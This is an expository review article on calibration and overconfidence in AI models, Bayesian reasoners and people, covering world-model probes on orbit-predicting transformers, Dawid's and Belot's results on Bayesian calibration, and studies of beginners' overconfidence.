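It is easier for a model to predict its own answer than to judge whether that answer is correct. The answer depends only on the model and the prompt, but its correctness also depends on the world. A model could correctly predict that it will name a certain city as a country's capital and still have no information showing that the capital is a different city.

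A model can sometimes report a general fault in its own behaviour. The same paper cites work by Betley and colleagues in which models trained on examples of insecure code could state that they write insecure code, although they hadn't been trained to describe this. But an accurate report of that tendency doesn't identify the faulty lines in a particular program.

The evidence therefore suggests that models have some self-knowledge about their behaviour, and that their consistency is a useful proxy for whether they are right. The proxy is useful because competent models are usually right when they are consistent. The near-zero correlation in untrained models shows that a model may not report even its consistency when asked for its confidence. A better confidence percentage or a better probe cannot reveal an error the model repeats unless the method draws on something besides how consistently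 the model gives that answer.

### When a model has to act on its confidence

In November 2026, Hu and colleagues placed errors of self-assessment within a broader classification of miscalibration, which has four kinds based on what the model produces and what that output should match.

| Kind | What should match | Example of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Probabilistic | A model's samples and a distribution given in the prompt | Simulated tosses of a coin with a 70% chance of heads don't come up heads 70% of the time |
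| Semantic | Confidence in a claim and how often such claims are right | A confident statement that "strawberry" contains two Rs |
| Distributional | The variety of a model's outputs and the variety of valid ones | Stories that keep returning to the same plots |
| Metacognitive | A model's estimate of its competence and its actual success | A thousand tokens of reasoning to add 2 and 3 |

The coin example shows that a model may state a probability correctly but not behave accordingly. In the studies that Hu and colleagues review, models given the 70% figure in a prompt could repeat it accurately, but their samples didn't match it.

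A model's misjudgement of what it knows and can do matters most in agents, which decide at each step whether to continue, use a tool or ask for help. Overconfident models may do arithmetic without a calculator or answer questions about recent events without searching. Underconfident ones waste time and money looking up things they already know. An early mistake can also lead an agent to follow a flawed plan through many later steps.

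Repeated errors take many searches to catch this way. Suppose the model with 100 questions looks up an answer whenever its confidence is below 80%, and the source is always right. It looks up the 20 questions it answered inconsistently and corrects the ten errors among them. To find the other ten errors, it would have to check all 80 of its consistent answers, because its confidence doesn't indicate which ones are wrong.

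## Does accurate prediction show that a model understands what it predicts?

Accurate, well-calibrated predictions do not show which mechanism a model has learned, because different mechanisms can produce the same predictions. Researchers investigate this by testing the model on new tasks or examining its internal workings. They have found that some accurate models learned little of the structure behind their data, and that others learned more of it than their mistakes suggested.

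### Ellipses and forces

In the early 17th century, Johannes Kepler described each planet's orbit as an ellipse with the sun at one focus. If a is half the length of the ellipse, e is its eccentricity and θ is the planet's angle from its closest approach, the planet's distance from the sun is

r = a(1 − e²)/(1 + e cos θ)

Isaac Newton later explained the same orbits by a force that depends on the masses m₁ and m₂ of the sun and the planet, with G a constant:

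F = Gm₁m₂/r²

Applying Newton's force moment by moment predicts the same positions for a lone planet as using Kepler's ellipse with his rule for the planet's speed. The two methods therefore have the same loss, and more data on undisturbed orbits could not separate them. But Newton's force can also be used to calculate how a passing star would change the orbit and how strongly the sun pulls on the planet, while the ellipse alone is not enough to calculate either.

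### A transformer that predicts orbits

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, recreated this situation with a transformer, the type of network behind most language models. They simulated 10 million solar systems, divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins with one token per bin, and trained the model, which had 109 million parameters, to predict the next positions. On new solar systems, its mean squared error one step ahead was about 6,000 times lower than the error from assuming that the planets stayed still. At 100 steps ahead, it was still about 1,000 times lower.

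Under Newton's laws, the next position is determined by the state, which consists of the masses, relative positions and relative velocities. To test whether the transformer relied on this state, Vafa and colleagues devised the inductive bias probe. A learner's inductive bias is the kind of pattern it tends to assume when the data fit more than one, so the probe gives a model very little data on a new task and examines how it predicts the rest.

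The probe is easiest to follow in another of their experiments, where each token is a step left, a step right or a pause on a line of five positions. Starting from position 1, "right, right, left" and "right, pause, pause" both end at position 2, while "right, right" ends at position 3. The researchers label each position 0 or 1 at random, fine-tune a copy of the model on 100 labelled sequences, and record its predictions for other sequences. They do this for 100 random datasets and calculate two measures:

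respecting states = P(same prediction | same state)

distinguishing states = 1 − P(same prediction | different states)

A model that uses the position should give the first two sequences the same label every time, and give the third a different label about half the time. A model that always predicts 0 gives sequences in the same state the same label, but it also fails to distinguish sequences in different states. The researchers rescale both measures so that a score of 1 is perfect and a score of 0 is uninformative.

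For orbits, where states vary continuously, the researchers fine-tuned 100 copies of the transformer on simple functions of the state and compared them with an oracle, a predictor that received the true state. The transformer often made similar predictions for very different states and different predictions for similar ones.

### The force test

Vafa and colleagues also fine-tuned the transformer to predict the gravitational force on the planets of our own solar system, using 1% of the true forces as training data. Its predictions for the rest were poor. They then fine-tuned it on the strength of the force in thousands of simulated systems and described its predictions using symbolic regression, which searches for a formula that fits a set of numbers. The search produced a different formula for each of five samples, including F ∝ cos(cos(2.19m₁)). Three of the five formulas did not contain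 distance. The same search recovered Newton's law every time when applied to an oracle's predictions.

They conclude that the transformer behaves as if it used a different law for each sample. But symbolic regression always returns some formula, so the strange ones may describe noise in poor predictions instead of rules that the model follows. The oracle also had the advantage of receiving the masses. The force on a planet is proportional to its mass, but that mass has almost no effect on its orbit in these simulations, so the transformer could not learn it from the positions. The only other information it received was two known force values from each test orbit.

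The transformer still failed in the test on our own solar system, which avoids this problem because the researchers rescaled the forces in each orbit to the same maximum. They also found no sign of Newton's law when they trained a model on pairs of bodies with similar masses, even though the motions of such pairs do reveal how the masses compare.

A smaller test used the language models o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. For each of five solar systems, the researchers gave them 450 positions and ten force values, without saying that the values were forces. Most of the models' predictions were poor. The models could presumably have stated Newton's law if asked, so they may have failed to recognise that it applied. All three are much weaker than today's leading models.

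### Othello and the line of five positions

The same pattern appeared in simpler settings. Vafa and colleagues trained five kinds of network on sequences of steps along the line and on games of Othello, a board game in which players capture each other's tiles. On the line, every network's top prediction was legal 100% of the time, though a model that always predicted a pause would have done as well. In Othello, which is much harder, the networks' top predictions were legal between 99.2% and 99.9% of the time. The table shows their scores on the probe.

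| Network | Line: respecting | Line: distinguishing | Othello: respecting | Othello: distinguishing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RNN | 0.57 | 0.80 | 0.63 | 0.80 |
| LSTM | 0.78 | 0.92 | 0.56 | 0.61 |
| Transformer | 0.48 | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.62 |
| Mamba | 0.57 | 0.87 | 0.68 | 0.73 |
| Mamba-2 | 0.62 | 0.86 | 0.65 | 0.69 |

The networks seemed to group Othello boards partly by which moves were legal. When the researchers fine-tuned a Mamba network to reconstruct the board, it often put tiles in the wrong places but produced a board with the same legal moves as the real one. All five networks had lower distinguishing scores for pairs of boards with the same legal moves than for other pairs. The transformer, for example, scored 0.46 on the former and 0.63 on the latter.

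### What the probe measures

The probe has an advantage over tests of prediction because it tests whether a model can apply what it has learned to new problems, as people who understand a mechanism usually can. But it fine-tunes models on arbitrary labels, and a model could represent the state of the board without using it to learn those labels. A low score therefore shows that the model doesn't readily extrapolate from the state, but the model may still represent it.

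Vafa and colleagues argue that the scores have practical value because networks with better scores also did better on new questions about the board, such as which player has more tiles. They report correlations of 0.46 to 0.97 without giving their direction. Recalculating them from the paper's tables gives values of nearly the same size, but better combined scores go with worse performance, largely because of one untrained network with an extreme score.

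Training the transformer on Othello games raised its accuracy on the question about tiles from 75% to 96% but lowered its distinguishing score from 0.84 to 0.62. So the probe appears to measure how a model generalises from a few arbitrary labels, which is narrower than understanding or a general tendency to transfer what it has learned.

### Three changes that produced force representations

In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) replied that the orbit experiment failed because of how the researchers had set up the model, and they identified three causes.

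The first was the encoding of positions. Each of the 7,000 bins began with a random internal representation, so the model had to learn from data which bins were neighbours. Liu and colleagues examined the original model with a linear readout, a weighted sum of its internal values, and could recover each coordinate with an R² of only about 0.86 (an R² of 1 is perfect). A circular orbit looked like a fuzzy cloud in the model's internal map, which would make it hard to calculate distances. In a simpler experiment with D training tokens and V bins, the error in the map followed

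1 − R² ≈ 0.52 × D^(−1.15) × V^(1.33)

Doubling the number of bins therefore multiplied the error by about 2.5, and doubling the data could not quite offset that increase. Liu and colleagues avoided the problem by giving the model the coordinates as ordinary numbers.

This exposed a second problem. When the model predicted from its own earlier predictions, small errors accumulated until the predicted planets fell into the sun or flew away. Adding random noise to the positions during training taught the model to correct such errors. With this training, it predicted orbits better than the best version with bins, whatever the amount of training data.

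The third change was to limit how many past positions the model could see. With a time step Δt, Newton's laws give approximately

next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × Δt²

so two positions are enough if the model can work out the acceleration. With 100 positions, it can fit an ellipse instead. The table shows how well a linear readout could recover each kind of quantity.

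| Positions the model could see | Force (R²) | Shape of the ellipse (R²) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | About 0.999 | About 0.9 |
| 100 | About 0.9 | About 0.998 |

The model that saw 100 positions also predicted better far into the future, because fitting a whole orbit is less sensitive to noise. So a developer who picked whichever of the two had the lower prediction error would have picked the one that represented ellipses more accurately than it represented forces.

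These results show that transformers can learn to represent forces, but that training them only to reduce prediction error may not be enough. But Liu and colleagues simplified the task. Every planet in their data orbited alone around a sun with the same gravitational pull, whereas the suns in the original experiment varied tenfold in mass. Two positions are enough to calculate a planet's velocity but not an unknown sun's pull, so their shortest context would have been too short for the original experiment.

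They also did not repeat the original fine-tuning tests. A linear readout shows that the model contains information about force, but not that the model uses it or could apply it to a new task. They chose a context of two positions because they already knew the form of Newton's law, which a scientist looking for an unknown law would not know.

### A good map and bad directions

A model's mistakes can also make it seem to have learned less than it has. In 2024, a study led by Keyon Vafa trained transformers on taxi routes through Manhattan. The best one chose legal turns 99% of the time, but the street map implied by its routes was full of impossible streets. *World Modeling in Transformers* (Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas, 2026) examined the same model's internals and found an accurate map.

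For 99.6% of intersections, researchers could identify the taxi's location from the model's internal activity at least 90% of the time. To check that the model used this location information, they altered the activity mid-route so that it represented the taxi at a different intersection, one move from its destination. For 94% of the intersections tested, the model chose the correct move from the new location in more than half of the trials.

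The model's errors came mostly from misidentifying the current intersection. Its representations of more than 4,000 intersections overlapped, so the wrong one could become active on long, unfamiliar routes. When the researchers strengthened the signal for the correct intersection, the share of routes without an illegal turn rose from 91.5% to 97.3%.

Intersections with the same legal moves had similar representations, which resembles the grouping of Othello boards. But this model also had an accurate map, and the grouping made its errors less harmful. When it mistook its location, a turn that was legal at the wrong intersection was often legal at the true one too. So grouping by legal moves does not show that a model lacks a more detailed representation.

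Whether a map formed depended heavily on the training data. The successful model had trained on random routes. In a model of the same size trained on slightly varied shortest routes, only 17% of intersections could pass the same location test.

The training objective mattered as well. Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025), in *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, argue that predicting tokens does not inherently reward a model for compressing the past into a compact, consistent state. They also train the model to predict its own next internal state. When Beckmann and colleagues added this objective to a smaller taxi model, the share of street connections they could read from the model rose from 82% to 95%.

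### Chess players and control systems

Chess gives stronger evidence that a model can predict well without learning all the rules. In *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, Balogh and Jelasity (2026) trained 24 transformers on chess games. The models trained on the most data predicted legal moves 99.75% to 99.98% of the time in ordinary test games. The researchers then played the models against an opponent that chose legal moves to make an illegal reply as likely as possible. This opponent forced an illegal move in 97% of games against a model trained on 10 million random games.

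A model trained on 16 million human games seemed more reliable, with a failure rate of about 39%. But the rate rose to 86% when its games began with 60 random moves. Its reliability had apparently depended on staying close to familiar positions.

Balogh and Jelasity could often reconstruct the board position from a chess model's internal activity, but this information seemed to have little influence on the model's next move. They looked only at the last layer, after most of the computation was done. The successful edits to the taxi model were at layer 11 of 48, so the chess models may have used a representation of the board in an earlier layer.

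A system can succeed at control tasks even if its model of the environment is poor. In *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026) call a model faithful if it preserves all the information about the environment's state and its internal predictions match what it would infer from the real next observation. None of the three systems they studied solved its tasks by modelling the environment faithfully.

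TD-MPC2 learned from images to swing up and balance a pole on a moving cart, even though its internal predictions had an R² of only about 0.30 after ten steps. When researchers removed the parts trained on reward and planned with the internal model alone, performance fell sharply. Another system, LeWM, had an R² of about 0.97 after ten steps but failed the same task, which requires planning much further ahead.

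### Does the wrong mechanism make a model overconfident?

A model can rely on the wrong mechanism and still be calibrated. In *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation*, Kina and Petersen (2026) trained classifiers to detect a collapsed lung in chest X-rays. In their training data, 75% of patients with the condition had a chest drain, a tube used to treat it, compared with 25% of patients without the condition.

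Suppose half the patients have a collapsed lung, and a model bases its diagnosis only on whether there is a chest drain. With 75% confidence, it predicts a collapsed lung if there is a drain and no collapsed lung if there isn't. Its predictions are correct for 75% of similar patients, so it is perfectly calibrated even though it has learned to recognise a treatment instead of a disease. If drains become equally common in patients with and without a collapsed lung, the model is right only half the time, and its 75% confidence is 25 points too high.

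Kina and Petersen's classifiers showed this pattern when tested on balanced data, overestimating the risk for patients with drains and underestimating it for those without. On cases where the drain was always misleading, one classifier had an AUROC of 0.23, far worse than chance. Adjusting its probabilities separately for patients with and without drains raised this to 0.73, so the network had also learned useful signs of disease. Each test set had only 100 images.

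A model with the right law can still be overconfident. If a Newtonian model assigns all its probability to the wrong mass for the sun, its predictions will be precise but wrong.

The orbit experiments do not show whether their models were overconfident. The force predictions were single numbers without probabilities, and neither Vafa and colleagues nor Liu and colleagues compared confidence with accuracy. A strange force law is evidence of a poor mechanism, but showing overconfidence would require a measure of the model's confidence in each force prediction.

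Systems that plan by predicting the effects of their actions provide more direct evidence. In *Lucid Dreaming for World Models*, Wen, Xu and colleagues (2026) found that such a system can make a sharp prediction for a combination of situation and action it has never experienced. In one test, the usual warning signal, the entropy of the predictions, flagged none of a simulated agent's 20 falls, but a signal trained to reflect how much experience supported each prediction gave a warning before all of them.

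*Towards Safe World Models* (2026) points out that a model can be well calibrated on average without being well calibrated for the plans a system chooses to carry out. A planner picks the plan with the best predicted result, so it tends to select plans whose predictions are too optimistic. If it compares 100 equally good plans whose predicted values contain random errors, it will usually pick one that the model has overrated.

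## Do ideal Bayesian reasoners escape the problem?

Bengs and colleagues concluded that a learner can represent its own ignorance only by starting from a prior, a set of beliefs it holds before seeing any data. An ideal Bayesian reasoner starts from a prior and revises it exactly as probability theory prescribes. It is well protected against overfitting, and under mild conditions its forecasts are calibrated in the long run if one of its hypotheses is true. If all its hypotheses are false, it can still become almost certain of one of them, and the updating rule includes no check for this error.

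### Averaging over hypotheses

A Bayesian reasoner gives every hypothesis a prior probability. The likelihood of a hypothesis is the probability it gave to the data that then appeared. Multiplying the two, and rescaling so that the results add up to 1, gives the posterior probability:

posterior ∝ prior × likelihood

To make a prediction, the reasoner averages the predictions of all the hypotheses, weighting each by its hypothesis's posterior probability. Large neural networks have too many parameters to compute this average exactly, so Bayesian methods for them approximate it.

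Suppose the reasoner treats every possible bias of a coin as equally likely and then sees r heads in n tosses. Its forecast is

P(heads next) = (r + 1)/(n + 2)

After one coin toss lands heads, a model that only minimised its log loss would forecast heads with certainty. The Bayesian forecast is 67%, because many other biases of the coin are still plausible.

Averaging also penalizes needless flexibility. Suppose a coin lands heads 12 times in 20, and the reasoner compares the hypothesis that it is fair with the hypothesis that it has an unknown bias. A 60% chance of heads fits the tosses 1.5 times as well as a fair coin does. But the second hypothesis also includes many biases that fit badly, so its average likelihood is only 0.4 times that of the fair coin. If the two hypotheses started out equally likely, the probability that the coin is fair is now about 72%.

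Grünwald and van Ommen (2017), in *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*, found this protection in an experiment where only four variables affected the outcome. The reasoner considered models with up to 50 variables and still predicted very well. Raising the limit to 100 made almost no difference.

### A forecaster who is certain of being calibrated

Dawid (1982), in *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian*, considered a forecaster who gives a probability of rain each day and learns the outcome before making the next forecast. The forecaster is coherent, meaning all their probabilities, present and future, fit together according to the laws of probability.

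Choose any endless series of days, using only information available before each day to decide whether to include it. Let pₖ be the share of the chosen days up to day k on which it rained, and πₖ the average forecast for those days. Dawid proved that the forecaster must give a probability of 1 to

pₖ − πₖ → 0

For example, the forecaster is certain that, in the long run, it will rain on about 30% of the days with forecasts close to 30%.

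The proof treats forecasting as a fair game. Each forecast is the forecaster's own expected value for the outcome, so they expect the next day's error to average zero, whatever has happened before. If we divide the first error by 1, the second by 2 and so on, the variance of the total cannot exceed π²/24, because 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … is finite. The total therefore converges, which forces the average error towards zero.

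Kadane and Lichtenstein (1982) report in *A Subjectivist View of Calibration* that a forecaster who gets no feedback expects to be calibrated on a set of interchangeable events only if they regard the events as independent. For example, if a coin is equally likely to have two heads or two tails, a forecaster who never sees the tosses gives heads a 50% chance every time, even though they know it will come up either 0% or 100% of the time.

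The probability of 1 in Dawid's theorem is the forecaster's own, so it doesn't guarantee that the forecasts will match the actual weather. In a comment published with the paper, Joseph Kadane gives the example of someone who is sure that it will rain on every odd-numbered day and on no even-numbered day. This person is coherent, so the theorem applies to them, but a few days of ordinary weather would prove them wrong.

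A poor record doesn't reduce this certainty. Suppose a coherent forecaster states a median for each day's temperature, and 80% of the temperatures so far have been above their medians. The forecaster must still give tomorrow's temperature a 50% chance of exceeding tomorrow's median, by the definition of a median, and must regard the record as a fluke.

Dawid uses the theorem to show that, under mild conditions, if a forecaster's hypotheses include the true one and the prior leaves no region of them out, the forecasts will almost certainly actually be calibrated. If the true hypothesis is missing, the forecasts may only look calibrated. Suppose it rains on half of all days, and each day has an 80% chance of being like the day before. A forecaster who treats days as independent coin tosses will end up saying 50% every day, which is calibrated overall. But it rains on 80% of the days that follow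 rain and on 20% of the others, so checking only the days after rain reveals the error.

A forecaster who discovers such an error would sensibly adjust later forecasts. Dawid points out that this adjustment is incoherent, because the forecaster already knew the record when making the original forecasts. He nevertheless concludes that people should replace their own probabilities when they clearly fail, as they would a medical diagnosis program. Kadane objects that no finite record can contradict a claim about an infinite limit, and asks what record should persuade a forecaster to change.

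Dawid doubted that any coherent forecaster could avoid the conflict by being calibrated whatever happened, and Oakes (1985) proved in *Self-Calibrating Priors Do Not Exist* that none can. For example, if it rains whenever the forecast chance of rain is below 50% and stays dry otherwise, every forecast is wrong by at least 50 percentage points.

### Sequences that defeat a Bayesian

In *Bayesian Orgulity* (2013), the philosopher Gordon Belot argues that this kind of certainty makes Bayesians arrogant ("orgulity" means pride). His main example is an endless sequence of 0s and 1s. A reasoner sees one digit at a time and states the probability that the whole sequence has some property that no finite number of digits can confirm or rule out, such as consisting only of 0s from some point on.

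Suppose a reasoner considers two hypotheses about a sequence of 0s and 1s and gives each a 50% probability. Under the first, every digit is a toss of a fair coin. Under the second, the digits start as fair coin tosses, but before each digit there is a 50% chance that the tosses stop, and from then on every digit is 0. The reasoner then sees a sequence with 1s at positions 1, 4, 10, 22, 46 and so on, where each position is twice the previous one plus 2, and 0s everywhere else.

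Each 1 proves that the tosses had not yet stopped, so the probability of an all-0 ending falls to 6% after the fourth digit and 0.1% after the tenth. But each run of 0s is longer than everything before it and raises the probability above 57% again. The reasoner therefore keeps changing its mind forever, even though the correct answer is that the sequence never becomes all 0s.

It was certain from the start that this would not happen. After m digits, the chance that a fair coin next produces m + 1 zeros in a row is 1 in 2^(m+1). This chance shrinks so fast as m grows that the coin will almost certainly produce only finitely many such runs.

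Belot proves that, on questions of this kind, every prior fails for infinitely many sequences. If more digits can always move the probability to either side of 50%, as in this example, the sequences for which the prior fails are also typical in a topological sense. This sense can be defined by a game in which two players take turns adding a block of digits to a sequence. A set of sequences is typical if the second player can always ensure that the resulting infinite sequence belongs to it. In this example, the second player can add enough 0s on each turn to push the probability above 50%, then a 1 to push it back down.

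Belot acknowledges that non-Bayesian methods fail on these problems too. He objects that a Bayesian can't admit that it might fail. A person might reasonably choose a method as the best available while suspecting that it could fail. But a Bayesian's method is its prior, and for questions like this, every prior assigns its own failure a probability of zero. Changing the prior to handle the sequences it failed on only makes it fail on others.

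### Three ways to reject the argument

Adam Elga's reply denies that rational probabilities must be countably additive. Countable additivity means that, for any infinite list of mutually exclusive events, the probability that one of them happens is the sum of their probabilities. A lottery breaks this rule if some whole number must win but each has zero chance of winning. Huttegger's *Bayesian Convergence to the Truth and the Metaphysics of Possible Worlds* describes Elga's result that without the rule, a reasoner can even be certain of failing to reach the truth. Elga's reply therefore allows for humility, but it gives up an assumption behind much of standard probability theory.

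Another reply is that topology should not guide what a reasoner takes seriously. In *Standards for Modest Bayesian Credences*, Cisewski, Kadane and colleagues point out that sequences of coin tosses in which the share of heads settles at half are atypical in Belot's sense. In a typical sequence, the share keeps swinging between nearly 0% and nearly 100%. A reasoner who gave every atypical set a probability of zero would have to expect such swings from any coin, whatever the evidence.

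In *Obligation, Permission, and Bayesian Orgulity*, Nielsen and Stewart respond that Belot does not endorse the conditions that Cisewski and colleagues attack, and that his argument has a stronger version. Belot's wording supports them. He objects that Bayesians are forbidden to doubt their success, which doesn't commit him to saying they should expect failure.

Huttegger denies that a learner can encounter an infinite sequence. However many digits the reasoner has seen, they are compatible with both success and failure. If the sequence in the example turned to 0s forever after position 46, the reasoner would converge on the right answer. Huttegger therefore uses a version of probability theory that treats two propositions as the same if they differ only by an event of probability zero, which leaves no failures to ignore. But in *Rethinking Convergence to the Truth* (2022), Huttegger accepts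 that standard probability theory can't adequately express the worry that some hypotheses may be forever beyond finite investigation, and proposes a different framework.

Huttegger's original reply considerably weakens Belot's main example for a reasoner that will only ever see finite data. It is less effective against another of Belot's examples, in which every weather forecast turns out wrong, because those errors are obvious within days. Real weather doesn't respond to forecasts, though an opponent in a game might respond to a player's predictions.

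### When every hypothesis is false

Bayesians have a more common problem than hostile sequences, which is that statistical models are rarely exactly true. Suppose a coin is fair, but the reasoner considers only two hypotheses, that it lands heads 40% of the time and that it lands heads 60% of the time. If they start out equally likely, then after H heads and T tails,

odds in favour of 60% = (0.6/0.4)^(H − T) = 1.5^(H − T)

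A lead of 12 heads makes the reasoner more than 99% sure of the 60% hypothesis. The numbers of heads and tails typically differ by about the square root of the number of tosses, or 100 after 10,000 tosses. The reasoner therefore becomes nearly certain of one false hypothesis, and which one depends on chance. The last column of the table shows the results for a coin that lands heads 51% of the time, which makes the 40% hypothesis slightly worse than the 60% hypothesis.

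| Tosses | Fair coin: chance of being over 99% sure of either hypothesis | 51% coin: chance of being over 99% sure of the worse hypothesis |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 27% | 10% |
| 500 | 62% | 17% |
| 10,000 | 91% | 2% |

With the fair coin, the reasoner's first forecast is right, because the average of 40% and 60% is 50%. More data then moves the forecast toward 40% or 60%, each ten points from the truth. With the 51% coin, the reasoner eventually favors the better hypothesis, but the risk that it confidently favors the worse one rises before it falls.

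Yang and Zhu found the same pattern for a broad class of models. *Bayesian model selection shows extremely polarized behavior when the models are wrong* (2018), an announcement of their research, compares the pattern to asking a sage whether a grey world is black or white. The sage answers "black" one time and "white" the next, with total confidence each time.

Their work was motivated by evolutionary trees, which show how species are related. Biologists had long noticed that Bayesian methods often gave a tree a probability close to 100% even when it was clearly wrong. The polarised behaviour may explain this, since competing trees may all rest on a simplified account of how genes change, and large genetic datasets are equivalent to many tosses.

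### Learning more slowly

Grünwald and van Ommen also tested their reasoner when all its hypotheses were false. They replaced about half the data points with points where every variable, including the outcome, was exactly zero. These points lay on the correct line but had no random noise, while every model the reasoner considered assumed the same amount of noise everywhere.

One of the available models still used the right four variables and correctly estimated its own average error. The reasoner instead favoured models with many irrelevant variables. Its predictions were poor and overconfident, with a larger squared error than it expected. It recovered only after a lot of data, and took longer with a limit of 100 variables than with a limit of 50.

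The reasoner went wrong even though its log loss was excellent. Averaging many bad models produced a forecast that was very precise near zero and vaguer elsewhere, which matched the uneven noise better than any single model could. In one run, this average had a lower total log loss than the best single model for about the first 100 points. After about 90 points, its lead was so large that the reasoner's own assumptions gave it a probability below e⁻³⁰, or about 1 in 10 trillion. A check for such improbable leads would have shown that an assumption was wrong, but Bayesian updating doesn't include one.

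Grünwald and van Ommen's remedy is to give the data less weight by adding a learning rate η:

posterior ∝ prior × likelihood^η

Setting η to 1 gives ordinary Bayesian updating, and setting it to 0 means the reasoner learns nothing. SafeBayes tries a range of values. For each value, it goes through the data in order and, at each point, averages the log losses of the individual hypotheses, weighted by their current posteriors. It then picks the η with the lowest total. Ordinary Bayesian methods of choosing η use the log loss of the averaged forecast instead, so they favor the combination of bad models that caused the problem.

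SafeBayes predicted far better than standard updating and was much less overconfident when the models were wrong, and it did only slightly worse when they were right. Grünwald and van Ommen admit that they chose an experiment that was especially hard for standard methods, but they cite later work in which SafeBayes also did substantially better on several real datasets.

Slower learning helps less with the fair coin. After 10,000 tosses, lowering η to 0.1 cuts the chance that the reasoner is over 99% sure of one hypothesis from 91% to 26%, but after a million tosses the chance is back to 91%. Under SafeBayes there would be no reason to lower η, since both hypotheses predict the next toss equally badly.

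Another possible remedy is bagging, which a comment on the blog post *When are Bayesian model probabilities overconfident?* (2024) recommends, citing work by Huggins and Miller. The reasoner draws many new datasets at random from its own data, calculates a posterior from each, and averages the posteriors. For the fair coin, this would reduce the chance that the reasoner is over 99% sure to about 2%, however many tosses there were.

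Neither remedy supplies the missing hypothesis that the coin is fair. A reasoner's posteriors always add up to 1 over the hypotheses it started with, so a posterior of 99% means only that one hypothesis has done much better than the others on the list. Adding "something else" to the list doesn't help unless that hypothesis also gives the data a probability. Bayesian reasoning accounts for uncertainty about which listed hypothesis is true, so it avoids the overconfidence that comes from trusting the single best fit. But to learn that the whole list is wrong, someone has to compare the forecasts with what happens, as Dawid recommended. With the fair coin, they would find that events forecast at 60% happen only half the time.

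## Do people and brains that learn from error become overconfident?

People who learn from their errors can become overconfident, especially after their first few successes. Feedback can also make people well calibrated if they state probabilities and then see many outcomes. The Bayesian reasoner with a false list of hypotheses lacked this check. According to the theory of predictive processing, the brain works by reducing prediction error. Under this theory, the brain can be well calibrated or overconfident, depending on how well it judges the reliability of its own expectations.

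### The beginner's bubble

Sanchez and Dunning (2018), in *Overconfidence among beginners*, ran six studies of how confidence changes with experience. In four of them, people learned to predict an outcome from several helpful but inconclusive clues. One task was to diagnose invented "zombie diseases" from a patient's symptoms, so nobody had relevant experience. *Skeptics say "do your own research." It's not that simple* (2022), Hot Air's repost of an article Dunning co-wrote, explains that participants in this kind of task found out after every case whether they were right.

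The beginners were not overconfident at first. They got 55% of diagnoses right and estimated their accuracy at 50%, according to Duke in *Bad News in the Event of a Zombie Apocalypse*. After some practice they were still right less than 60% of the time, but their estimate had risen to 73%. Sanchez and Dunning call this surge in confidence the beginner's bubble. Confidence then levelled off while accuracy slowly improved, and later began to rise again.

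Their explanation is that beginners form theories after too few cases, and that these theories are full of errors. People refine the theories when later cases contradict them. For example, suppose a beginner considers ten unrelated rules for telling sick patients from healthy ones, all of them useless and right only half the time. After five cases, there is an 87% chance that at least one rule has been right at least four times. After 50 cases, the chance that any rule has been right at least 40 times is less than 1 in 8,000.

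The bubble resembles overfitting, since both involve a learner mistaking chance features of a small sample for a pattern. People also trust small samples too much in other settings. In *Can we shift belief in the 'Law of Small Numbers'?*, two groups answered six questions about small samples before any training and averaged fewer than two correct answers. But the image networks that Carrell and colleagues studied became overconfident only when they trained repeatedly on the same pictures, whereas the human beginners became overconfident while seeing new cases. The networks' confidence grew because larger weights lowered the log loss, and the human studies give no evidence of a similar process in people.

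The other two studies looked for the same pattern outside the laboratory. In surveys, people's ratings of their own financial literacy rose sharply among young adults, levelled off among older ones and rose again late in life. Their actual knowledge increased more slowly and steadily with age. Comparing age groups gives weaker evidence than following the same people over time, because generations differ in more than experience. A researcher interviewed in Nautilus' *A little bit of science knowledge is a dangerous thing* describes a similar result for science, with the largest gap between confidence and knowledge among people who know a moderate amount.

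### Five minutes with a list of symptoms

A little study can have the same effect as a little practice. Hong, Son and Kim (2026), in *Metacognition and diagnostic decision-making*, asked 86 students to diagnose real illnesses, such as measles and meningitis, from symptoms that appeared in three stages. One group had no preparation, another studied a sheet of diseases and symptoms for five minutes beforehand, and a third could consult the sheet throughout. Everyone saw all the symptoms in the first set of cases but could stop early in the second. The table shows overconfidence averaged over the three stages, and how often people asked for more information in the second set.

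| Preparation | Overconfidence, first set | Overconfidence, second set | Asked for more after stage 1 | Asked for more after stage 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16 points | 19 points | 60% | 45% |
| Five minutes with the sheet | 33 points | 31 points | 42% | 33% |
| Sheet available throughout | 6 points | 12 points | 60% | 61% |

The students who had studied for five minutes were the most overconfident and the least likely to ask for more. In the first set, they were also 9 points less accurate than the unprepared group, so more than half of the 17-point difference in overconfidence came from extra mistakes rather than extra confidence. In the second set, the groups did not differ significantly in accuracy, so extra mistakes are a weaker explanation there.

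The third group doesn't represent experts well, because its members could look up the answers they had forgotten. They were less confident than the unprepared students but no more accurate. The experiment also doesn't prove that overconfidence made the second group stop early, since the five minutes of study could have affected both their confidence and when they stopped. Stopping early still matters for learning, because a person who asks for no further evidence is less likely to discover an error.

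### Knowing how to use a zipper

In 2002 the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil published twelve studies of what they called the illusion of explanatory depth, people's tendency to think they understand how things work better than they do. *Understanding, fast and shallow* describes the procedure. Participants learned a seven-point scale from examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding, then used it to rate how well they understood 48 items, such as a zipper or a can opener. They wrote step-by-step causal explanations of four of the items and rated themselves again. Later they answered a question that required knowledge of the mechanism, read an expert's explanation, and gave further ratings.

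People rated their understanding of how things work lower after trying to explain it. Ratings fell less, or not at all, for other kinds of knowledge, such as national capitals, film plots and procedures like cooking pasta. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* gives making an international phone call as another example of such a procedure.

Rozenblit and Keil suggested several reasons for the difference. A person asked for the capital of Peru either can or can't produce a name, but an explanation has no obvious end, because each part of a mechanism has its own mechanism. People often retell stories and carry out procedures, which gives them chances to discover what they don't know, but they rarely have to explain how a zipper works. When a device's parts are visible, people may mistake what they can see for what they already know. They may also confuse knowing what a device does with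 knowing how it works. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* points out that someone who asks how a Bluetooth speaker works usually wants to know how to connect a phone to it, not to learn about radio waves.

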